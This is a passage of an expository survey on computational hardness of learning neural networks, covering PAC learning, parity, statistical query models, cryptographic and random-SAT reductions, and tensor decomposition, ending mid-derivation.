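# Which functions can neural networks learn efficiently? Computational hardness results and the open question of the learnable class

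## What does it mean to learn a class of functions efficiently?

A neural network is a function with adjustable numerical weights, and training sets those weights using examples of inputs and their correct outputs. Researchers in computational learning theory study which unknown functions a training procedure can recover from examples with a feasible amount of computation. For neural networks, they ask which functions training can closely approximate in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input dimension $d$, the network's size and the inverse of the tolerated error.

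By the universal approximation theorem, a network with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as one likes, provided the layer is wide enough. The theorem puts no practical limit on the width and gives no method for finding the weights, so it does not settle which functions networks can learn efficiently. Livni, Shalev-Shwartz and Shamir (2014), in *On the Computational Efficiency of Training Neural Networks*, point out that networks with one hidden layer can express every yes-or-no function of $d$ bits, but only if the number of neurons may grow exponentially with $d$. Networks of polynomial size, given enough layers, can still carry out any computation that a computer finishes in polynomial time. They can therefore express functions that cryptographers designed so that nobody can predict their values from examples. If that cryptography is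 sound, networks can efficiently learn only some of the functions they can express, and nobody has characterised which ones.

### Targets, classes and success

The *target* is the unknown function that produced the labels, and the *function class* is the set of functions it might be. The learner (the training algorithm) can be designed for the class but not for the particular target. Learning is defined for a class because any single function fixed in advance can be learned trivially, by an algorithm that ignores the data and outputs that function.

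The class that matters most in what follows consists of two-layer networks, which have one hidden layer (papers also write "one-hidden-layer" or "depth-2"):

$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{k} a_i\,\sigma(w_i\cdot x+b_i).$$

Each of the $k$ neurons takes a weighted sum of the input's coordinates, adds a constant $b_i$ and applies a fixed nonlinear function $\sigma$. The network outputs the sum of these results, weighted by the $a_i$. The most common choice of $\sigma$ is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, $\sigma(t)=\max(t,0)$.

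The standard definition comes from Leslie Valiant, who in 1984 set out to "explore the limits of what is learnable as allowed by algorithmic complexity". *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (Servedio, 2025) gives the modern version. The learner receives independent examples $(x,f^*(x))$, where $f^*$ is the target and $x$ comes from an unknown distribution $D$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, it must return a hypothesis $h$ that disagrees with $f^*$ on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of fresh inputs from $D$. A class is efficiently *PAC learnable* (probably approximately correct) if one algorithm does this in polynomial time for every target in the class and every $D$. The definition is "probably" because the sample may be unlucky, and "approximately" because some inputs may be too rare to appear in it. The hypothesis must also take only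 polynomial time to evaluate. Otherwise a learner could return the raw data with an instruction to search all candidates whenever a prediction is needed, which would only move the hard computation from training to prediction.

For real-valued targets the usual measure of error is the squared loss, $\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\,(h(x)-f^*(x))^2$. Its natural yardstick is the *trivial predictor*, the constant that always outputs the average label, whose loss is the variance of $f^*$. Li, Zadik and Zampetakis (2024), in *On the Hardness of Learning One Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, define *weak learning* as beating that constant by at least an inverse polynomial:

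$$\mathbb{E}\,(h(x)-f^*(x))^2\;\le\;\mathrm{Var}(f^*)-\frac{1}{\mathrm{poly}(d)}.$$

When the labels are $+1$ and $-1$ equally often, the trivial predictor outputs 0 and has loss 1, and a loss of $1-1/d^3$ already counts as weak learning. Because weak learning requires so little, a proof that no efficient algorithm achieves it is a strong negative result. A technique called boosting can turn a weak learner that works under every input distribution into an accurate one. Boosting fails in general for a learner that works under only one particular distribution, so in that setting weak learning does not imply accurate learning.

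Whether a class can be learned efficiently also depends on what the learner may output. A *proper* learner must output a member of the prescribed class, for instance a two-layer network with $k$ neurons, while an *improper* learner may output any function that is quick to evaluate. Improper learning can be much easier. For example, a two-layer network with the activation $\sigma(t)=t^2$ computes a quadratic polynomial in $x$ with about $d^2/2$ coefficients, however many neurons it has, so linear regression on all products $x_ix_j$ finds a good predictor without finding the neurons' weights. Livni and colleagues use this approach to learn networks with squared activations and any fixed number of layers. They also note that finding the weights that best fit a training set is NP-hard for threshold neurons, but this result applies only to proper learning and does not rule out an efficient improper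 learner.

In practice, people train networks by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which repeatedly draws a small random batch of examples, computes how the loss on the batch changes with each weight, and moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. The trained network is usually larger than the target requires, which makes SGD an improper learner in most applications.

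### One class, three questions

Livni and colleagues separate three things one can ask about any class: whether a network of moderate size can express its members, how many examples it takes to learn, and how much computing time. (Textbooks often speak of approximation, generalisation and optimisation, the division from which Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, starts.) Parity shows how far apart the answers can lie. The inputs are vectors of $d$ signs, each $+1$ or $-1$, and the target is the product of the signs in an unknown subset $S$ of the coordinates:

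$$\chi_S(x)=\prod_{i\in S}x_i.$$

If we write the input as bits, with 1 for each $-1$, the label indicates whether the number of ones at the positions in $S$ is even or odd. With $d=30$, there are $2^{30}$ subsets, and so just over a billion possible targets.

A small network can express each of them. Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, give the construction. Let $t$ be the number of ones inside $S$, a weighted sum that a single neuron can form. Three ReLU neurons with output weights $1,-2,1$ compute

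$$\max(t-2i+\tfrac12,0)-2\max(t-2i,0)+\max(t-2i-\tfrac12,0),$$

which equals $\tfrac12$ when $t=2i$ and 0 at every other whole number. One such bump for each even value of $t$, multiplied by 4, with 1 subtracted from the total, gives $+1$ for even $t$ and $-1$ for odd $t$. For $d=30$ the even values run from 0 to 30, so 48 neurons suffice, and in general about $3d/2$. All of the neurons share one weight vector, the one that marks the members of $S$, and that vector is the whole secret.

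Few examples determine the subset. On uniformly random inputs, a wrong subset agrees with the right one exactly half the time, so it survives 40 examples with probability $2^{-40}$. There are fewer than $2^{30}$ wrong subsets, and the chance that any of them survives is below one in a thousand. A cruder version of the count works for every finite class $H$ and every input distribution. A hypothesis with error above $\varepsilon$ fits $m$ examples with probability at most $e^{-\varepsilon m}$, so

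$$m=\frac1\varepsilon\left(\ln|H|+\ln\frac1\delta\right)$$

examples are enough to make every surviving hypothesis accurate. For parity with $d=30$ and $\varepsilon=\delta=0.01$ that comes to about 2,540. Since the size of the class enters only through its logarithm, Servedio can note that a polynomial number of examples suffices even for the class of all Boolean circuits of polynomial size. Data is rarely the bottleneck in this subject. What may take exponential time is finding the hypothesis that fits.

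For parity, the subset $S$ can be found efficiently by solving linear equations. If inputs are written in bits, each example is a linear equation modulo 2 in the unknowns $s_1,\dots,s_{30}$, where $s_i=1$ if $i$ belongs to $S$. For example, with three coordinates, input 110 with an odd label gives $s_1+s_2=1$, input 010 with an even label gives $s_2=0$, and input 101 with an even label gives $s_1+s_3=0$. So $s_1=1$, $s_3=1$, and the subset is $\{1,3\}$. Gaussian elimination solves the system for $d=30$ in tens of thousands of bit operations, and the number of operations grows only like $d^3$.

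A small network can express parity, forty examples are enough to determine it, and Gaussian elimination finds it. Gradient descent nevertheless fails. When Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues trained a ReLU network with $10d$ hidden neurons, far more than it needs to express parity, accuracy fell as $d$ rose, and at around $d=30$ it stayed at chance. Barzilai (2026) points out in *A Distribution-Free Separation Between Learned and Fixed Features* that one can design unusual networks whose training simulates Gaussian elimination, so the belief that networks cannot learn parity efficiently concerns the architectures and training methods in ordinary use.

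Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* that a correct explanation of why training works cannot apply to every target a network can express, because it would then wrongly imply that training learns parity efficiently. The targets that people meet in practice must have some property that parity lacks.

### What the learner may ask

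Whether parity is efficiently learnable seems to depend on how the learner uses the data. Gaussian elimination treats every label as an exact equation, so a single wrong label among forty can ruin the result. If each label is flipped at random with some fixed probability below one half, most of the equations still hold, but elimination is useless. The fastest algorithm for this noisy problem in Servedio's survey takes time $2^{O(d/\log d)}$, only slightly faster than trying all subsets.

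Michael Kearns captured the difference with the *statistical query* (SQ) model, in which the learner receives approximate averages over the data instead of individual examples. The learner names a function $\phi(x,y)$ of input and label and a tolerance $\tau$, and gets back some number within $\tau$ of the average of $\phi$. Anyone with about $1/\tau^2$ random samples can answer such a query by averaging, so a class that is learnable with polynomially many queries and inverse-polynomial tolerance is learnable from samples too. Averages can still be estimated when labels are flipped at random, and Kearns proved that every class efficiently learnable from statistical queries remains learnable at any flip rate below one half. He also proved that parity is not efficiently learnable from statistical queries. The model's main attraction is that such lower bounds can be proved without unproved assumptions,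 whereas a lower bound against every algorithm that reads samples needs a *hardness assumption*, an unproved belief that some other problem has no polynomial-time solution. However, an SQ lower bound does not apply to methods like Gaussian elimination.

A narrower model allows only *correlational* statistical queries (CSQ). The learner names a function $\phi(x)$ of the input alone, with values between $-1$ and $1$, and receives $\mathbb{E}[y\,\phi(x)]$ up to an error $\tau$; Pozdnyakov (2026), in *On (not) learning the Möbius function*, uses it in this form. Gradient descent on the squared loss fits the pattern. The gradient of $\tfrac12(f_\theta(x)-y)^2$ with respect to the weights $\theta$ averages to

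$$\mathbb{E}[f_\theta(x)\nabla f_\theta(x)]-\mathbb{E}[y\,\nabla f_\theta(x)],$$

and the labels enter only through the second term, a list of correlations. When the labels are $\pm1$ and the learner knows the input distribution, the restriction costs nothing, because any $\phi(x,y)$ is then a function of $x$ plus $y$ times another function of $x$. With real-valued labels it does cost something, since an SQ learner can ask for the average of $y^2\phi(x)$ and a CSQ learner cannot.

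*Full distribution access* is at the generous end of the range. In *On the Connection Between Learning Two-Layer Neural Networks and Tensor Decomposition*, Mondelli and Montanari (2018) give the learner an oracle that computes exact expectations over the true data distribution, as if it had unlimited samples. Parity again shows how much exact answers help. Assign a different prime $p_i$ to each coordinate and ask for the average of $y\prod_i(1+p_ix_i)$ on uniform inputs. The product expands into a sum over all subsets, and every term except the one for $S$ averages to zero, so the answer is exactly $\prod_{i\in S}p_i$. With the primes 2, 3 and 5, an answer of 10 means $S=\{1,3\}$. One exact query therefore solves a problem that no polynomial number of approximate queries can. But if the query is scaled to lie between $-1$ and $1$, the answers for two different subsets can differ by less than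 $10^{-46}$ when $d=30$, and any realistic error hides the difference. Even with their oracle, Mondelli and Montanari derive a hardness result for certain two-layer networks, under an assumption about a problem on tensors.

### Conditions that change the answer

The input distribution can matter as much as the class. Take formulas that are an OR of polynomially many ANDs of input bits. For arbitrary inputs, the fastest algorithm that Servedio reports takes time about $2^{d^{1/3}}$, ignoring logarithmic factors in the exponent. For uniformly random bits, there is an algorithm that takes time $d^{O(\log(d/\varepsilon))}$, which is only slightly more than polynomial. A random input satisfies an AND of $t$ bits with probability $2^{-t}$, so the learner can discard the long ANDs and lose almost no accuracy. An adversary who chooses the distribution can put all the weight on inputs where the long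 ANDs matter. Much of the work on networks assumes standard Gaussian inputs to exclude difficulty that comes only from adversarially chosen distributions.

Whether a network can be learned efficiently also depends on its weights. Hardness proofs usually let an adversary choose them, though Mondelli and Montanari draw them at random, and learnability proofs often exclude difficult choices. *Most Neural Networks Are Almost Learnable* (2023) lists several polynomial-time algorithms for two-layer networks, under distributions such as the Gaussian, that require the matrix of hidden weights to be non-degenerate, and one for ReLU networks on Gaussian inputs that instead requires the number of hidden neurons to be constant. Even the signs of the output weights $a_i$ can determine whether learning is efficient. *Learning Positive Linear Combinations of ReLUs in Fully Polynomial Time* (2026) gives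 an algorithm for Gaussian inputs that runs in time polynomial in $d$, $k$ and $1/\varepsilon$ when every $a_i$ is positive. Li and colleagues show that if the $a_i$ may take either sign and the labels carry a little Gaussian noise, even weak learning is hard once $k$ grows faster than $\sqrt{d\log d}$, assuming that a standard lattice problem is hard.

### Hermite polynomials

On uniform $\pm1$ inputs, the $2^d$ parities form an orthonormal basis: each has average square 1, the product of any two different ones averages to zero, and every function of the input is a unique weighted sum of them. Hermite polynomials do the same job for Gaussian inputs. For a single standard Gaussian variable $t$, the first four, scaled to have average square 1, are

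$$h_0=1,\qquad h_1=t,\qquad h_2=\frac{t^2-1}{\sqrt2},\qquad h_3=\frac{t^3-3t}{\sqrt6}.$$

The coefficient of a function $\sigma$ on $h_j$ is the average of $\sigma(t)h_j(t)$. For the ReLU, the first four coefficients are about 0.399, 0.5, 0.282 and 0, and their squares add up to about 98% of the ReLU's average square. In $d$ dimensions, we multiply Hermite polynomials of different coordinates. The degree of the product is the sum of their degrees, just as the degree of a parity is the number of coordinates in its subset.

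The property that later arguments use most concerns directions. For unit vectors $u$ and $v$ and a standard Gaussian vector $x$,

$$\mathbb{E}\,[h_j(u\cdot x)\,h_k(v\cdot x)]=\begin{cases}(u\cdot v)^k & \text{if } j=k,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Two random directions in $d$ dimensions have an inner product of about $1/\sqrt d$, so a degree-$k$ polynomial along a guessed direction has a correlation of only about $d^{-k/2}$ with the same polynomial along the true direction. For $d=100$, the correlation is about 0.1 when $k=1$ and 0.0001 when $k=4$.

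## Are small networks hard to learn when the data can be arbitrary?

A PAC learner must succeed on every target and every input distribution, so anyone proving hardness can choose both. Researchers have used this freedom to show that very small networks are hard to learn, assuming certain problems in cryptography or logic are hard.

### Fitting a three-neuron network

The oldest result comes from *Training a 3-Node Neural Network Is NP-Complete* (1992), in which Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest studied a network of two hidden neurons and one output neuron. Each neuron outputs 1 if the weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a cutoff, and 0 otherwise. They proved that deciding whether any choice of weights reproduces a given list of labelled examples is NP-complete. A polynomial-time method for this problem would therefore give one for every problem whose solutions are quick to check, which almost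 nobody expects.

The proof encodes a colouring puzzle as a training set. Given some subsets of $\{1,\dots,d\}$, can one colour the numbers red and blue so that no subset is all one colour? The examples are the zero vector with label 1, each unit vector $e_i$ with label 0, and, for each subset, the sum of its unit vectors with label 1. Suppose some weights fit these examples, and the output neuron fires only when both hidden neurons do. Colour $i$ red if the first hidden neuron outputs 0 on $e_i$, and blue otherwise. The first neuron outputs 1 on the zero vector, so its cutoff is negative. If a subset were all red, each of its unit vectors would have a weighted sum at or below that cutoff, and their total would be no higher. The neuron would then output 0 on the subset's example, whose label is 1. The same argument rules out an all-blue subset, so the weights give a valid colouring. A valid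 colouring likewise gives weights that fit. (Extra inputs and examples exclude output neurons that compute something other than an AND.)

This does not settle whether such networks are learnable, because the learner does not have to return a three-neuron network. Livni and colleagues show that fitting is easy with a larger network. If the last hidden layer has at least as many neurons as there are examples, random weights below it will typically make the layer's outputs on those examples linearly independent. Solving a linear system for the output weights then fits every label exactly. The difficulty of fitting therefore came from requiring a small network. However, a network that large usually overfits, so it may predict badly on new inputs.

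A learner can also return a different kind of function from the one it is learning. Servedio gives a proof, again through a colouring problem, that ORs of three ANDs of input bits, some of them negated, are hard to learn properly, that is, by returning a formula of the same form, unless randomised polynomial-time algorithms can solve NP-complete problems. Learning them improperly is easy. Any such formula is also an AND of clauses, each an OR of three bits or negated bits, and there are at most $(2d)^3$ possible clauses, which is 216,000 for $d=30$. The learner keeps every clause that holds on all the examples with label 1, and predicts 1 when all the clauses it kept hold.

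NP-hardness is therefore unsuitable for ruling out improper learners, and there is evidence that it cannot be made to work. *From average case complexity to improper learning complexity* (Daniely, Linial and Shalev-Shwartz, 2013) cites a theorem by Applebaum, Barak and Xiao showing that many standard reductions from NP-hard problems cannot prove that improper learning is hard unless the polynomial hierarchy, a tower of complexity classes built on NP, collapses.

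### Learning to decrypt

Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant started instead from public-key cryptography. In a public-key cipher, anyone can encrypt with a published key, but decryption needs a private one. An eavesdropper can therefore create training examples $(w,b)$ by picking a random bit $b$ and encrypting it to get a ciphertext $w$. The target function is the decryption function, so if a learner predicts its output on fresh ciphertexts, she can read messages meant for someone else.

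A predictor only slightly better than chance is enough to break the cipher. If it is right 51% of the time, it outputs 1 on encryptions of 1 two percentage points more often than on encryptions of 0, and no efficient test can tell the two apart by an inverse-polynomial margin if the cipher is secure. The eavesdropper can use a predictor of any form, so any class that contains the decryption functions of a secure cipher is hard to learn, even weakly or improperly.

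Proving that simple networks are hard to learn then requires a cipher that a simple network can decrypt. Kearns and Valiant made decryption simpler by moving part of the work into the input. Suppose the RSA cipher uses the small primes 5 and 11, so that $N=55$. Encryption cubes a number modulo 55, which turns 7 into 13. Decryption raises 13 to the secret power 27. Anyone can compute the repeated squares of 13 modulo 55, which are 13, 4, 16, 36 and 31, so the eavesdropper can include them all in the training example. Only the choice of which of these numbers to multiply is secret. Since $27=16+8+2+1$, decryption computes $13\cdot4\cdot36\cdot31$, which leaves remainder 7. Multiplying a chosen subset of numbers takes a much shallower circuit than raising to a power. Kearns and Valiant thus showed that networks of threshold neurons with some constant number of layers are hard to learn if RSA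 or similar ciphers are secure.

### From a lattice problem to a two-layer network

In *Cryptographic Hardness for Learning Intersections of Halfspaces*, Klivans and Sherstov extended the hardness result to two-layer networks by using a cipher with simpler decryption. A halfspace is the set of inputs on which a single threshold neuron outputs 1, and an intersection of $k$ halfspaces is the set on which $k$ such neurons all output 1.

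Their chain starts from a problem on lattices. A lattice is the set of all whole-number combinations of some basis vectors in $n$ dimensions. In the *unique shortest vector problem*, one must find a lattice's shortest nonzero vector, given that it is shorter than every vector in any other direction by some factor, here about $n^{1.5}$. Oded Regev built a cipher on this problem and proved that any efficient test that distinguishes its encryptions of 0 from those of 1 could be used to solve every instance of the lattice problem, including the hardest ones.

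The private key of Regev's cipher is a number $H$ between $\sqrt N$ and $2\sqrt N$, where $N=2^{8n^2}$. The public key is a list of whole numbers $A_1,\dots,A_m$, each chosen so that $A_iH/N$ is very close to a whole number. For one marked entry, that nearby whole number is odd. To encrypt 0, the sender adds up a random subset of the list and takes the remainder modulo $N$. To encrypt 1, the sender does the same and also adds half of the marked entry, which shifts the product with $H/N$ by about a half. The holder of $H$ decrypts a ciphertext $W$ as 0 if $WH/N$ is within $\tfrac14$ of a whole number, and as 1 otherwise.

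Next, this check has to become an intersection. Round $H/N$ to $\ell$ binary places, with bits $b_1,\dots,b_\ell$ after the point, and write the ciphertext in bits as $W=\sum_j x_j2^j$. The product is a sum of terms $b_ix_j2^{j-i}$. Terms with $j\ge i$ are whole numbers and do not affect the distance to the nearest whole number, so we can drop them. What is left is a weighted sum of the input bits,

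$$S(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{\ell}\sum_{j<i}b_i\,2^{j-i}x_j,$$

which lies between 0 and $\ell$. The ciphertext encodes 0 exactly when $S(x)$ avoids the interval from $i+\tfrac14$ to $i+\tfrac34$ for every $i=0,\dots,\ell-1$, that is, when all $\ell$ of the conditions

$$\left(S(x)-i-\tfrac12\right)^2>\tfrac1{16}$$

hold.

These conditions are quadratic in $x$, while halfspaces are linear. Klivans and Sherstov also show that no intersection of polynomially many halfspaces can compute the decryption function from the ciphertext bits alone, because the function contains parity. So they add every product $x_ix_j$, which anyone can compute from $x$, to the input, and each quadratic condition becomes a halfspace in the longer input. Finally, they add useless coordinates until the number of halfspaces is only $d^\varepsilon$, where $d$ is the new input dimension and $\varepsilon>0$ is an arbitrarily small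 constant. This increases the dimension only polynomially, so a polynomial-time algorithm for learning intersections of $d^\varepsilon$ halfspaces under arbitrary input distributions would solve the lattice problem in polynomial time.

A two-layer network can compute such an intersection. Let $h_1,\dots,h_k$ be the outputs of $k$ hidden threshold neurons. The sum $2(h_1+\dots+h_k)-2k+1$ equals 1 when they all equal 1 and is at most $-1$ otherwise, so its sign is the label. Livni and colleagues note that the hardness also holds for ReLU networks, because two ReLU neurons can replace one threshold neuron. For integers $z$, the difference $\max(z,0)-\max(z-1,0)$ is 0 when $z\le0$ and 1 when $z\ge1$.

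Klivans and Sherstov applied the same argument to a second cipher by Regev, based on *learning with errors* (LWE). In LWE, the secret is a vector $s$, and an attacker sees many vectors $a$, each with a noisy value of $a\cdot s$ modulo a prime. An algorithm that efficiently learns intersections of $d^\varepsilon$ halfspaces could be used to solve LWE, even if it only works when the weights are polynomially bounded integers.

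### Random constraints

These proofs cover only networks with at least $d^\varepsilon$ hidden neurons, while no polynomial-time algorithm was known even for networks with two. Daniely and colleagues narrowed this gap without relying on a cipher. They assumed instead that it is hard to certify that a random logic puzzle has no solution.

In a random $K$-SAT formula, each clause is an OR of $K$ randomly chosen true-or-false variables, each possibly negated, and a solution is an assignment of values that satisfies every clause. Once the number of clauses exceeds a large enough multiple of the number of variables $n$, a random formula almost surely has no solution. An algorithm *refutes* random formulas if it labels most of them unsatisfiable and never gives that label to a formula that has a solution.

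A learner can be used to tell solvable formulas from random ones by treating constraints as inputs and the unknown solution as the target function. One runs the learner on the sample and checks whether its hypothesis predicts the labels well. If the formula has a solution, some function in the class explains all the labels, so the hypothesis must do well. If the formula is random, the labels are (after some preparation) coin flips, and the hypothesis almost certainly does not do well, whatever kind it is, because the learner has read too little data to choose among enough hypotheses. For example, a learner that reads 1,000 bits in all, counting its examples and its own random choices, can return at most $2^{1000}$ different hypotheses. Any single hypothesis is right on at least three quarters of 10,000 coin-flip labels with probability at most $2^{-1250}$, so the chance that any of the possible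 hypotheses is that accurate is below $2^{-250}$.

The 2013 paper assumed that refutation is hard for a broad family of constraints, and concluded that intersections of halfspaces are hard to learn whenever the number of halfspaces grows with $d$, however slowly. Allen, O'Donnell and Witmer soon showed that the assumption was false. In *Complexity theoretic limitations on learning DNF's*, Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz (2014) kept the method but assumed only that random $K$-SAT is hard to refute. Specifically, they assumed that for every power $c$ there is a clause length $K$ for which no polynomial-time algorithm refutes random formulas with $n^c$ clauses in $n$ variables. The best algorithms they knew of needed about $n^{K/2}$ clauses.

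The number of halfspaces the proof needs depends on how the labels are made. If each clause were its own example, every label would be 1, because a solution must make every clause true, and the constant 1 would fit perfectly. The proof therefore groups the clauses into bundles of $q$, labels each bundle 1, and then, with probability 1/2, replaces each bundle with a fresh random one labelled 0. If the formula has a solution, it fits these labels only if it makes every fresh bundle false. It makes a given fresh bundle true with probability $(1-2^{-K})^q$, which is about $1.6\times10^{-6}$ for $K=3$ and $q=100$. To make this negligible across polynomially many bundles, $q$ must grow faster than $\log d$. Once the solution is fixed, each clause in a bundle is a halfspace over a suitable encoding of its variables, so the bundle is an intersection of $q$ halfspaces.

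Under this assumption, networks with slightly more than $\log d$ hidden threshold neurons are hard to learn. For every fixed $c$, no efficient algorithm can achieve even an error rate of $\tfrac12-1/d^c$, which is only slightly better than guessing, because boosting would turn it into an accurate learner.

### How few neurons suffice

Later proofs needed even fewer halfspaces. In *From Local Pseudorandom Generators to Hardness of Learning* (2021), Daniely and Vardi proved the same result for any growing number of halfspaces. They assumed that certain functions whose output bits each depend on only a few input bits can stretch a short random string into a much longer one that no efficient algorithm can tell from random.

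Tiegel (2026), in *Improved Hardness Results for Learning Intersections of Halfspaces*, regards that assumption as less standard and returns to lattice assumptions. If no quantum algorithm solves the relevant lattice problems in time $2^{o(n)}$, then no polynomial-time algorithm learns intersections of more than about $\log\log d$ halfspaces. This is a stronger assumption than that of Klivans and Sherstov, who only had to rule out polynomial-time algorithms, but a $2^{o(n)}$ algorithm would be a major breakthrough in cryptography.

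According to Tiegel, no polynomial-time algorithm is known for two halfspaces with arbitrary inputs, and there is little evidence that none exists. *Learning Intersections of Two Margin Halfspaces under Factorizable Distributions* (2025) notes that the known polynomial-time algorithms make strong assumptions about the inputs, such as that they are Gaussian. For arbitrary inputs, *Learning Functions of Halfspaces* (Alman, Patel and Servedio, 2026) gave the first algorithm that runs faster than exponential time. It learns any function of $k$ halfspaces in time $2^{\sqrt d\,(\log d)^{O(k)}}$.

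When an example has label 0, the learner can't tell which halfspace excluded it. For two halfspaces, the algorithm guesses random directions until one lines up slightly with the first halfspace's weight vector. It then keeps only the inputs far out in that direction, or only those far out in the opposite one. Nearly all the inputs it keeps fall on the same side of the first halfspace, so their labels are either almost constant or almost entirely decided by the second halfspace, which linear programming can learn. Finding such a direction takes about $2^{\sqrt d}$ guesses, ignoring logarithmic factors in the exponent. That is far from polynomial, so nobody knows whether a network with two hidden threshold neurons is efficiently learnable on arbitrary data.

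### Random weights do not help

All these proofs choose the network's weights as carefully as its inputs. Trained networks might have better-behaved weights, with some property that makes learning easy. *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks with Natural Weights* (Daniely and Vardi, 2020) tests this idea by drawing the weights at random. Its networks add up the outputs of about $\log^2 d$ hidden ReLU neurons and clip the sum to the range from 0 to 1. (Clipping takes two more ReLU neurons, so strictly these are three-layer networks with a tiny second hidden layer.) Each hidden weight is drawn independently from a normal distribution or a uniform distribution, or is $r$ or $-r$ with equal probability. An adversary sees the weights and then chooses the input distribution. The learner succeeds if, with probability at least $\tfrac34$, its mean squared error is at most $\tfrac1{10}$.

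Under the random $K$-SAT assumption, no polynomial-time algorithm can learn networks with random weights on arbitrary inputs. Therefore, a property shared by at least 90% of these networks is not enough to make them efficiently learnable on arbitrary inputs. Linear independence of the hidden weight vectors is one such property, so the algorithms that use it to learn from Gaussian inputs also depend on the assumption about the inputs.

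Linear algebra suggests why random weights do little to make a network easier to learn when the data can be arbitrary. For any matrix $M$, a neuron with weights $w$ satisfies $w\cdot(Mx)=(M^{\top}w)\cdot x$, so transforming the inputs by $M$ is equivalent to replacing $w$ with $M^{\top}w$. If the random weight vectors are linearly independent, we can choose $M$ to map them to any target weights. An adversary who chooses the inputs after seeing the weights can therefore make a random network on transformed inputs compute the same labels as a hard-to-learn network on the original inputs.

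### Where the hard inputs come from

The hard inputs in these proofs are unlike ordinary data such as photographs and sentences. In Klivans and Sherstov's proof they are ciphertexts with all the products of their bits attached, and in Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz's they are encodings of random clauses. The theorems rule out only an efficient algorithm that succeeds on every distribution, so there could still be one that learns every small network on the data people actually have.

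Somewhat larger networks can be hard to learn even when the input distribution is simple. *From Local Pseudorandom Generators to Hardness of Learning* shows that intersections of $d^\varepsilon$ halfspaces remain hard to learn when the input bits are independent and share the same bias. Other proofs establish hardness for shallow networks on Gaussian inputs. In these cases, the difficulty comes from the target function rather than from an unusual input distribution.

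## Does knowing the whole data distribution remove the difficulty?

In the proofs for arbitrary data, an adversary chooses the input distribution and the learner does not know it. Mondelli and Montanari removed both sources of difficulty by using standard Gaussian inputs and giving the learner full access to the data distribution. Assuming that a certain tensor problem is hard, they proved that no polynomial-time learner can find a network of about the right size that predicts noticeably better than a constant.

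### What the theorem covers

The target is a two-layer network with no offsets and with every output weight equal to 1:

$$y(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{r}\sigma(w_i\cdot x),\qquad \sigma(t)=a_0+a_1t+a_3t^3,\quad a_3\neq 0.$$

To choose the weights, one draws $r$ independent Gaussian vectors, subtracts their average from each, and rescales the results to length 1. The number of neurons, $r$, must lie between $d^{3/2+\delta}$ and $d^{2-\delta}$ for some fixed $\delta>0$. When $d=10{,}000$, $d^{3/2}$ is one million and $d^2$ is 100 million, so $r=5$ million falls in between.

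The learner must return $r$ weight vectors of length 1, which define a network $\hat y$ with the same activation. With high probability over the target's weights, every polynomial-time learner then has

$$\mathbb{E}\,(y(x)-\hat y(x))^2\;\ge\;(1-\eta)\,\mathrm{Var}(y),$$

where $\eta$ tends to 0 as $d$ grows. A learner with unlimited time could find the true weights and reach zero loss. Matching the constant is easy, because a learner can return its weight vectors in opposite pairs $v$ and $-v$, whose linear and cubic terms cancel.

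The theorem excludes a learner that lowers the loss by a fixed fraction, say 1%, for all large $d$. Because it gives no rate at which $\eta$ shrinks, it does not exclude weak learning, which requires only an inverse-polynomial improvement.

The lower bound behind the theorem also applies when the learner outputs a network with $R$ neurons, but it is then weakened by a factor $1-(R/r)\,\eta$. It remains nontrivial when $R=10r$, but can become trivial if $R/r$ grows with $d$.

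### The data contain one tensor and nothing else

The proof starts by rewriting the target. Let $T=\sum_i w_i\otimes w_i\otimes w_i$, which is a $d\times d\times d$ array with entries

$$T_{abc}=\sum_{i=1}^{r}w_{ia}\,w_{ib}\,w_{ic}.$$

Such an array is a tensor of order three, just as a matrix is a tensor of order two. Expanding the cubes gives

$$y(x)=a_0r+a_1\Big(\sum_i w_i\Big)\cdot x+a_3\sum_{a,b,c}T_{abc}\,x_ax_bx_c.$$

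The tensor determines the cubic part directly. It also determines the linear part, because every $w_i$ has length 1 and so $\sum_a T_{aac} = \sum_i w_{ic}$.

Anyone who has $T$ can therefore label any input, create as many examples as she likes, and estimate any bounded average over the data to within any inverse-polynomial error. Full distribution access gives a learner nothing that she could not work out from $T$. (An answer with unlimited precision, like the single exact query that revealed a parity, is a stronger tool than this simulation covers.)

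The learner must therefore recover the $w_i$ from $T$, a task called *tensor decomposition*. For matrices, the same task generally has no unique answer. For example, $u^2+v^2$ equals $\tfrac12(u+v)^2+\tfrac12(u-v)^2$, so a sum of squares does not determine which squares were added. By contrast, $u^3+v^3$ can be written as a sum of two cubes in only one way.

Wein (2022), in *Average-Case Complexity of Tensor Decomposition for Low-Degree Polynomials*, notes that a random tensor of order three has only one decomposition as long as the number of terms $r$ is below some constant times $d^2$. Counting equations and unknowns makes this plausible. With $d=10{,}000$ and $r=5$ million, there are $5\times10^{10}$ unknown weights and more than three times as many equations, because each of the $d(d+1)(d+2)/6\approx1.7\times10^{11}$ distinct entries of $T$ gives one. The tensor therefore determines all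 five million neurons, and the only open question is how long it takes to compute them.

### A good network must contain some of the true weights

A learner can sometimes predict well without finding the true weights. For example, if the activation were $\sigma(t)=t$, it could predict perfectly by setting every weight vector to the average of the true ones. Mondelli and Montanari had to show that nothing similar happens for their cubic networks.

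They use the Hermite polynomials. Since $t^3=\sqrt6\,h_3(t)+3h_1(t)$, the rule for two directions turns the loss of a network with $r$ neurons into a distance between tensors:

$$\mathbb{E}\,(y-\hat y)^2=(a_1+3a_3)^2\Big\|\sum_i w_i-\sum_i\hat w_i\Big\|^2+6a_3^2\,\|T-\hat T\|^2.$$

Here $\hat T$ is the tensor that the learner's weights produce, and $\|\cdot\|^2$ is the sum of the squared entries. Centring the weights made $\sum_i w_i$ nearly zero, so the linear part of the target has almost no variance. Almost all the variance, about $6a_3^2r$, is in the cubic part.

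Expanding the last term gives

$$\|T-\hat T\|^2=\|T\|^2-2\sum_{i,j}(w_i\cdot\hat w_j)^3+\|\hat T\|^2.$$

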